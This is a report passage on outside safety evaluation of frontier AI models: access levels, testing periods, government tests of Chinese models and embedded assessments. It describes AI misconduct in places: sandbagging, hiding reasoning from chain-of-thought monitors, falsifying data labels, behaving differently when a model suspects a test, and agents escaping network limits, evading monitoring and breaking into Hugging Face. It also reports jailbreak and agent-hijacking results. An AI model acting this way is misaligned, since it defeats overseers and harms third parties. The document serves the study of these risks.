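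The dispute was over military use of Claude, not the quality of anyone's tests. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. According to an NNSA spokesperson quoted there, the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology. The spokesperson's statement did not mention red-teaming, but the NNSA would need to run Claude to red-team it.

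By September the administration was divided, with a senior Pentagon official reaffirming the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). It is unclear whether the NNSA has tested any Claude model since February. If it stopped, Anthropic lost its only known source of classified nuclear testing over an unrelated disagreement. A developer that falls out with a private evaluator can look for another, but the US government controls access to its nuclear secrets. Even when relations are good, staffing limits testing, because few people understand weapon design and the NNSA also needs them for the stockpile.

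Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that secrecy is a safeguard. A proliferator who saw a list of the weapon questions a model answered correctly would know which of its answers to trust. Even announcing that a certain model gives useful help would draw the attention of the people most likely to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar reasons for holding back its own work. It warns of information hazards, where the published facts are themselves dangerous, and attention hazards, where publication draws people to a dangerous idea. It releases material from the workstream only after experts have reviewed it.

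This is a good reason to keep questions, answers and detailed scores secret, and probably also to delay news of a bad result until the developer has fixed the problem, but not to withhold everything else. The NNSA or the developer could say which models the agency tested, whether the tests came before release, how long they took, and whether the developer changed anything as a result, without describing a weapon. A second team of cleared specialists could also check the evidence without making it public, by repeating the NNSA's assessment and publishing only whether it agreed. That team could come from another national laboratory or from Britain, which already exchanges nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement.

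## How developers that test little are evaluated from outside

Some developers publish so little about their own safety tests that most of what the public knows about their models' dangers comes from outsiders. These developers include Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Outsiders seldom get early access to their models and usually test them after public release, without an invitation.

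### What the companies report

The table shows what each company has reported about a recent model. The rows for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral come from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison, and some of these companies have since released newer versions.

| Developer | Model | Its own tests for severe risks | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Biology, chemistry, hacking and honesty | Unnamed evaluators for hacking; Scale AI for nuclear and radiological refusals |
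| Z.ai | GLM-5 | No details | None, by its own account |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None reported | None reported |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |

#### xAI

xAI has disclosed the most of the six, though often late. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. The tests in it were mostly public benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and a set of hacking exercises.

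An outsider can check whether a company follows its own published rules without access to its models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, applied this check to Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model xAI announced a week after publishing its safety framework. The framework set a limit of 50% on a test of how often a model lies under pressure, and the new model lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued in the model card that this was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and was less capable than Grok 4. Even if xAI is right, a limit that a company can waive when a model exceeds it gives outsiders little assurance.

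In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 before the company used it widely internally. It said the testers had worked for more than five weeks with a helpful-only or base model. By that account, they had better access than most developers gave. But xAI did not name them, and none is known to have published anything about the work. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so the institute relied on the Grok 4.1 model card, which does not specify any outside testing. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

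That makes xAI look slightly more secretive than it was. By then it had published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which mentions that unnamed outside evaluators tested the refusal policy on an early version. Grok 4.5 launched without a card, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 without a model card*, but SpaceXAI, as xAI now also calls itself, did publish one.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) is much fuller. With safeguards off, the model reproduced 79.7% of the known software flaws in a public hacking benchmark, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SpaceXAI judged the model to be below its framework's thresholds for dual-use knowledge. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version and says they confirmed its findings on hacking.

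In the card, SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name. Nearly all evaluated commercial skills such as coding, legal work and mechanical design. The exception is Scale AI, which measured how reliably the model refused nuclear and radiological requests. SpaceXAI does not say who tested the model's hacking ability, what they tried or how long they had.

SpaceXAI also reports tests of whether Grok can help build its successors. The Future of Life Institute had found no data on this for Grok 4.1. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 worked for five hours on speeding up its own chat service. It worked through 297 possible changes, and three of its contributions now run in the live product. SpaceXAI presents these results as a strength of the product and doesn't tie them to a risk threshold in the card, whereas OpenAI treats such results as evidence about one.

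*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company released Grok 4.7 in September with further safety upgrades.

#### The Chinese companies and Mistral

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral may test more than they publish. Alibaba has safety staff in its Qwen model team and its company-wide security team. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company with being open about misaligned behaviour, including an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. They accused Mistral's leaders of consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI.

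Chinese companies also have to carry out security assessments before they offer a model to the public. But no binding national rule or standard explicitly covers severe risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, so a company can comply fully without testing for them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its evaluation requirements for dangerous abilities cover only cyberattacks.

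Z.ai is the only one of the four Chinese companies to have answered the institute's surveys, and its answers became less reassuring. In 2025 it said it had worked on "general safety issues" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. It also said its outside evaluators could use a version of the model without safety training, make unlimited queries and publish without its approval. In 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The model's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on a hacking benchmark as a measure of skill, but does not discuss the risk.

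### How outsiders test a model after release

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of leading models. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, and the developer has no practical way to prevent a test. Unlike someone using a chat window, an evaluator with the weights can run the same version for years, keep its questions private and study the model's internal workings.

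An evaluator can also remove a model's refusals, usually by training it further on example answers to harmful requests. This produces a rough substitute for the helpful-only version that a cooperative developer would supply. In a 2023 study, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest model they modified then refused about 1% of the harmful requests on two benchmarks.

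Size is a growing obstacle. A university laboratory cannot easily run the largest open models, and even governments have trouble with some of them.

Outsiders can test closed models only through the public product, with its filters on. One such test is Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, which combines five tests of harmful or biased answers. In results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98 out of 1, slightly above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.80 and Mistral Large 0.67. On a larger Stanford benchmark of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, Mistral scored 0.40 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94.

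A company that publishes nothing about severe risks can still have a product that refuses harmful requests. But these benchmarks measure how a model responds to such requests, not how much harm it could do. GLM's high score is also less reassuring if users can download the model and train it to stop refusing.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American government institute, has published the best-known series of tests of this kind. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies.

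When CAISI evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, which phrases requests to get past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

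CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the scores with a method from educational testing. In this method, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is assumed to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task that matches its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results and put the models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any one task were about 12 times as high.

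CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matched the best models on public science and mathematics questions, but solved only 44% of a private set of programming tasks, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its results are good evidence that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 look stronger than it was, but not that DeepSeek misreported anything.

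The evaluation of V4 covered only ability and cost. CAISI published no update on jailbreaking or hijacking, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses found in 2025.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before the date by which it planned to release the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious possible result was running arbitrary code on the target, which K3 never did and the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

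In the other test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

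K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users cannot do, so the comparison of abilities probably understates how much more K3 would help a typical attacker than those models would. K3's release set-up also limited which tests the evaluators could run, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark.

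### Chinese and independent evaluators

Chinese institutions test models too, including American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote a risk framework in 2025. It defines yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and Western models in seven areas and published the results as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

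No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or automated AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical weapons. Later that year Concordia launched a public monitoring service that covers developers in China, the United States and Europe. It combines measurements of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, partly filling the gap left by companies that publish neither.

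This work shows that China has the expertise to test for severe risks, even though the companies' own reports seldom reflect it. It matters especially for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because a Chinese developer may find it easier to act on findings from Shanghai than on criticism from the US Department of Commerce. But Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds its own models, and CAICT answers to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry.

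Private Western evaluators have done less. In METR's preliminary tests in 2025, that year's DeepSeek models performed about as well on long autonomous tasks as the best American models of late 2024. SecureBio and OpenAI ran biology tests on Chinese models as part of OpenAI's decision on whether to release gpt-oss, and OpenAI had an interest in the Chinese models scoring high.

### What testing after release can achieve

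Public weights give uninvited evaluators deeper access to a model than many invited evaluators get, but the weights reveal much less about the developer. They do not show whether training rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, which is the sort of problem METR found by questioning Anthropic. They also do not show what the developer knew before release or whether anyone objected.

The bigger limitation is timing, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. The K3 assessment came close to avoiding this problem by appearing while Moonshot still controlled the weights. But Moonshot had no duty to respond, and would have had only four days to do so. A longer gap between launching a model as a service and releasing its weights would give outsiders a real chance to influence the release decision without burdening the developer much.

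Late results are still useful to other people. A company choosing a model for its software agents can avoid one that obeys hidden instructions, and defenders can estimate when a certain level of hacking skill will be freely available. If open Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones, people will be able to download similar abilities without the American models' safeguards roughly eight months later.

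The American government is also not a neutral judge of Chinese technology. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a legitimate concern for a government but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

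There are reasons to trust the measurements more than the press release. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks on the public weights and easily expose a false score. CAISI has also published results that favour a foreign competitor, finding V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The government's interests probably influence CAISI's choice of tests more than its results. Neither of its 2026 reports on V4 and K3 includes a test for biological weapons, although such a test would matter most for open models, which anyone can retrain. CAISI may have run one and kept the result secret.

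### Uninvited tests of closed models

A researcher who tests a closed model without permission depends on an account that the company can cancel. Testing a safeguard means sending requests it is meant to catch, so the researcher looks like an attacker to an automated system. Terms of service often forbid such requests, and a breach can lead to suspension or, in principle, a lawsuit. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the illustrator Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce frames from films, as he and the psychologist Gary Marcus recounted in 2024.

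In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose adapting a practice from software security, where companies have learned to welcome flaw reports from outsiders. Researchers would file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company affected, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

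A promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has already lost their account, so in an earlier paper, from 2024, Longpre and colleagues also called for a technical safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from suspension. A company might provide this by letting universities vouch for researchers, or by giving suspended users an independent appeal.

The proposal bases protection on what people do, such as reporting the flaw promptly and not harming anyone, rather than on what they call themselves. This deals fairly well with the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. Enforcement would still be slower and more expensive, because someone has to judge each case.

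Existing reward schemes for outside researchers fall well short of the proposal. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's scheme covers conventional security flaws but explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have no public scheme. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 and OpenAI up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that works across many dangerous biology questions, but both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, although it expects advance notice.

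A voluntary safe harbour would benefit the public most at companies such as xAI, which run closed models and disclose little about outside tests, but these companies are also the least likely to offer one. It matters little for open models, because researchers can test them without an account that the developer could cancel.

### Whether outside testing discourages in-house work

There is only weak evidence that companies decide they don't need their own evaluators when governments and nonprofits test their models for free. DeepSeek reported no tests for severe risks for R1, before CAISI had published anything about its models, or for V4, after CAISI had published a long list of faults. On that record, outside testing neither replaced in-house work nor prompted it. Z.ai stopped commissioning outside tests between 2025 and 2026, and published no more of its own.

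At other developers, in-house and external testing have tended to grow together. When Meta took on outside partners for Muse Spark, it also published far more in-house testing than before, and OpenAI and Anthropic do a lot of both. This does not prove that one causes the other, since rich companies under public scrutiny can afford both and evaluators prefer to study the most capable models. Settling the question would require the size of each safety team over several years, which the companies do not publish.

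The case that official approval discourages extra work is stronger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of deferring entirely to the Chinese government on the most serious risks, which they called "complete passivity". A company that has passed the state's security assessment may see no reason to look for dangers the assessment leaves out. Uninvited tests are less likely to have this effect, because they give the company no approval to rely on and come too late to help it decide whether to release the model.

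## What outside evaluators can see before a model is released

Outside evaluators who test a model before release usually work remotely. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluators send it tasks through an application programming interface (API), as business customers do. What they can find depends on which version of the model they test, how much of its workings they can see, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into levels and argues that deeper access helps evaluators avoid false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

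### From the public interface to the model's internals

Evaluators with the least access use the same filtered service as any customer. This lets them see what an ordinary user could get from the model, which is what a test of the safeguards should measure. They learn much less about how dangerous the model would be without the safeguards, because when a request is blocked, they can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. Limits on the number of requests can also leave them with too few results for a reliable estimate.

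The filters that screen requests and answers are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them off for an evaluator without changing the model. This keeps evaluators from mistaking a blocked answer for a failed one. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the highest level of access they had given anyone, and reported that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro got no deeper access than use of the model without filters. Google DeepMind let these testers send more requests than customers could, but capped the number.

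A model without filters can still refuse, because its developer trained it to. In OpenAI's in-house test of GPT-6 Astra on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the model scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 90% when it counted them as right. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model reached it depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. SecureBio, which tested the same model, left refused questions out of its main scores, which could mislead if the model refuses the hardest questions more often than the rest.

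A helpful-only model lets evaluators measure the answers a standard model would refuse to give, instead of guessing at them. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had allowed outsiders this level of access for GPT-5. But the extra training that makes a model more willing to answer can also change its skill. The helpful-only Astra did slightly better than the standard version on one of OpenAI's biological prediction tests and slightly worse on another, so evaluators do best with access to both versions.

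A model's raw chain of thought can show whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill, declined to help or did badly on purpose. It can also reveal that the model succeeded by cheating. Summaries are a poor substitute. When UK AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks with Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Apollo Research could read the raw reasoning of Astra but not of GPT-5.6 Sol, so when it measured how often models suspected they were being tested, it had to compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5.

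Even raw reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous subjects wrong and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol made under the same instructions.

Access can include log-probabilities as well as the model's text. These show how likely the model was to produce each word, including words it did not choose. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving the correct short answer to a dangerous question. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 13% chance of seeing no correct answer, and may then conclude that the model does not know it. The log-probabilities would show the 2% directly. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, since evaluators need fewer samples.

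Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. They can reveal things the model does not write down, such as whether it is treating a situation as a test. Evaluators who can also change activations can look for harmful behaviour that no prompt triggered. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any outside evaluator had tried such "white-box" methods on a closed model. Evidence that these methods work came mainly from open models, on which anyone can use them.

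Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples, can bring out an ability that prompting missed. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download, because an attacker could fine-tune them too. OpenAI has offered outside evaluators some fine-tuning in the past, but Charnock and colleagues treat it as an advanced form of access rather than ordinary practice.

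Background information helps evaluators interpret all these results. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Evaluators who know which dangerous subjects the developer removed from the training data know where to probe, and those who see the developer's results can notice conflicts with their own. For GPT-5, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

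METR got much more information about Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, METR received the model's scores and those of other Anthropic models on 212 benchmarks, along with answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an employee who studies how AI affects the company's research. METR relied mainly on this evidence and supplemented it with its own tests. It concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR could hardly have tested so many capabilities itself, but its conclusion depends partly on the accuracy of Anthropic's numbers.

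More of one kind of access cannot always make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for an evaluator with the complete training data. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend packages that combine different kinds of access. The most basic package includes a helpful-only model, raw reasoning, the option to switch off filters, and a limited amount of information. The middle one adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, and a detailed account of the developer's testing methods, and they consider it clearly feasible for today's companies.

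### How long evaluators get

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other testers of the same models may have had less. The table adds figures for later models. Those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 come directly from the developers' system cards. The blogger miclchen collected the others from earlier cards for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help and some checks by hand.

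| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

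Under the European Union's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and every period in the table is much shorter. xAI says unnamed outsiders had more than five weeks with Grok 4, which would exceed 20 business days, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Developers often leave testing times out of their system cards, so the typical period could be longer or shorter than those reported here.

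Some evaluators get no time to test a model before its release. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before it was released.

A short testing period limits what evaluators can find as well as how sure they can be of it. Charnock and colleagues estimate that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run tests they already have but cannot design new ones, adapt their software to the model or repeat failed runs. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is an example. The institute found that Astra could control the content of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor, but the institute could not complete tests with Astra working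 as an agent, so it could not tell whether Astra would actually do so.

If evaluators start earlier, the developer may still be changing the model, so their results may not hold for the released version. But a checkpoint close to the final one may arrive too late for thorough work. The sensible compromise is to let evaluators build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun them on the final candidate. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both kinds of checkpoint for GPT-5.

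### When a model suspects a test

Lack of time harms evaluation most when a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research had already raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and the model speculated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo needed further experiments to interpret the model's behaviour and expected them to take a significant amount of time to develop. According to the system card, which miclchen quotes, Apollo therefore decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

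Apollo's position is that it does not know, but readers may be reassured by a system card that lists Apollo among its testers and reports no serious findings. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's position.

Apollo reported results for GPT-6 Astra but gave a similar warning. It had access to a nearly final version for three days, and could run large numbers of tests with visible reasoning on only two of those days. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in samples from Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning 41% of the time at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Running a test 10,000 times gives a precise rate, but that rate could still be misleading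 if the model would act differently outside a test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing research group AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that shows this worry is justified. When researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning saying it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot run this experiment.

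Reading a model's reasoning does not catch every case of awareness either. Anthropic found signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, but in its written reasoning only 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the internal patterns linked to awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research argues that outsiders should therefore get access to a model's activations by default whenever the model might be hiding its awareness. It also wants developers to share any steering tools that their own staff use, unless the developers can show that an alternative works as well. Apollo has an interest in wider access because its work depends on it, but the o3 result gives good grounds for the request. However, steering changes the model, so misbehavior in a steered model does not prove that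 the released model would misbehave.

Some alignment tests are still useful when a model is aware of being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. More realistic tests may also arouse less suspicion. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, far below Apollo's figures. After OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is better evidence than a test the model recognises half the time, although excluding those cases cannot rule out unexpressed awareness. The replay also relied on records of employees' work, which outsiders seldom have.

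### OpenAI's guidance on testing agents

Results are also harder to interpret when a model acts as an agent, because the score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to choose the harness based on the claim they want to support.

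OpenAI recommends measuring the most a model can do with the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable user would plausibly have. Comparisons between models should use the same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them. A test of safeguards should match a realistic attacker. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, it used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that reused a successful jailbreak throughout long tasks. A tester who only typed prompts could have underestimated what an expert attacker would achieve.

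The token budget can affect results as much as the design of the test. In UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest limit. When scores are still rising at the limit, OpenAI advises evaluators to report them as a lower bound and, where possible, to give the expected cost of each success. An attack that works only once in twenty attempts may still be a serious threat if each attempt costs little.

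OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether the scores measure what they appear to. A model may have seen the answers in training, or a task may be impossible because a file is missing. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR stopped counting successes the model achieved by cheating. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or strong signs of awareness in 52% of samples, compared with none in the control condition.

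The advice is sound, and OpenAI supports it by giving evaluators guidance on elicitation and, where needed, reasoning traces. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex. That makes sense for finding the limits of OpenAI's own models, but a comparison that used only Codex might underrate another company's model that works better with different tools.

The guidance has two important gaps: it doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, where a model's awareness of being tested causes the most trouble, and it sets no minimum testing time. Evaluators need time to follow its advice to find a strong harness, try larger budgets and inspect samples by hand. Apollo had three days with Astra, a little over three months after OpenAI published the guidance.

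### Security, confidentiality and staff time

Developers have real reasons to limit access, which vary with the kind of access. Theft is the main concern with access to a model's internals. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and activations and gradients (the signals used in training) could in principle help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Even an honest evaluator could leak a list of weaknesses in the filters, or carry knowledge of one company's methods to a competitor it also tests.

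Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. An API can return selected activations or run a fine-tuning job while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person to the information they need, and log what they do. Confidentiality agreements can address the remaining risks, though they may restrict what evaluators publish. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could work on the developer's premises.

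More ambitious technical methods are not yet ready for routine use. For example, a secure enclave is a protected computing environment that can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the questions. But current versions need all parties to be online at once, and tools of this kind still handle very large computations poorly. Some companies have simpler ways to keep an evaluator's tests confidential. Anthropic states on its transparency website that its settings for outside tests prevent the storage of content, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind also does not keep inputs and outputs.

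OpenAI has shown that it is practical to give outside evaluators more access than ordinary users but less than its own staff. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards through a special API that showed how each layer had responded to a request. This let them look for weak points much more systematically than ordinary users could, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI staff who attacked the safeguards could also read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies.

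A developer's technical controls offer less protection against carelessness by an evaluator. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, models acted against real people, although no weights were stolen. A developer could reasonably ask evaluators to show that they can contain and monitor a model before giving them a version without safeguards.

Security is a weak explanation for short testing periods. A developer that gives an evaluator a helpful-only model for three days has already accepted most of the risk of misuse, and another two weeks would add relatively little. The main obstacles are the staff time needed to support evaluators and the possible delay to the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and agreeing on standard terms in advance, which would reduce the demand on staff, but no technical measure removes the commercial cost of a delay.

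## Evaluators who work inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators can use a developer's internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, usually while working in its offices. They need this access to learn how the developer uses its models inside the company, which even unlimited API access would not show them. Evaluators first carried out an embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, and the terms of these assessments are still changing.

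### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Developers use their newest models before anyone else can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) calls this internal use a key source of both benefits and risks. An agent that writes code for its developer may be able to alter the software that trains its successor, or the monitor that watches it. The danger depends on the agent's permissions, whether the monitor covers its work, and what employees do when the monitor raises an alarm, none of which an evaluator can learn from a copy of the model.

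In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got around the limits on their internet access, evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but it is right about the timing. An outsider who tested an earlier checkpoint might have noticed that the model was inclined to break rules, but would not have learned that the containment and monitoring around it were weak.

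Hosting evaluators on site can be more secure than giving them remote access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, points out that remote evaluators need login credentials that work over the internet, and that an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's network can steal them. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, although the key only gave access to public models. Evaluators on site can use the company's own laptops in a locked room, as the European Central Bank's inspectors do when they visit a bank. The drawback is that they may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and employees may tell them things in casual conversation that they have not told their managers.

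### The first assessments

In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and report that the researcher found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that people inside a company can find faults that remote testers would miss, because a replica built for outsiders might well have left out the detail that caused the problem. But one person examined only part of the monitoring, so the exercise provides little evidence about how well the rest of it worked.

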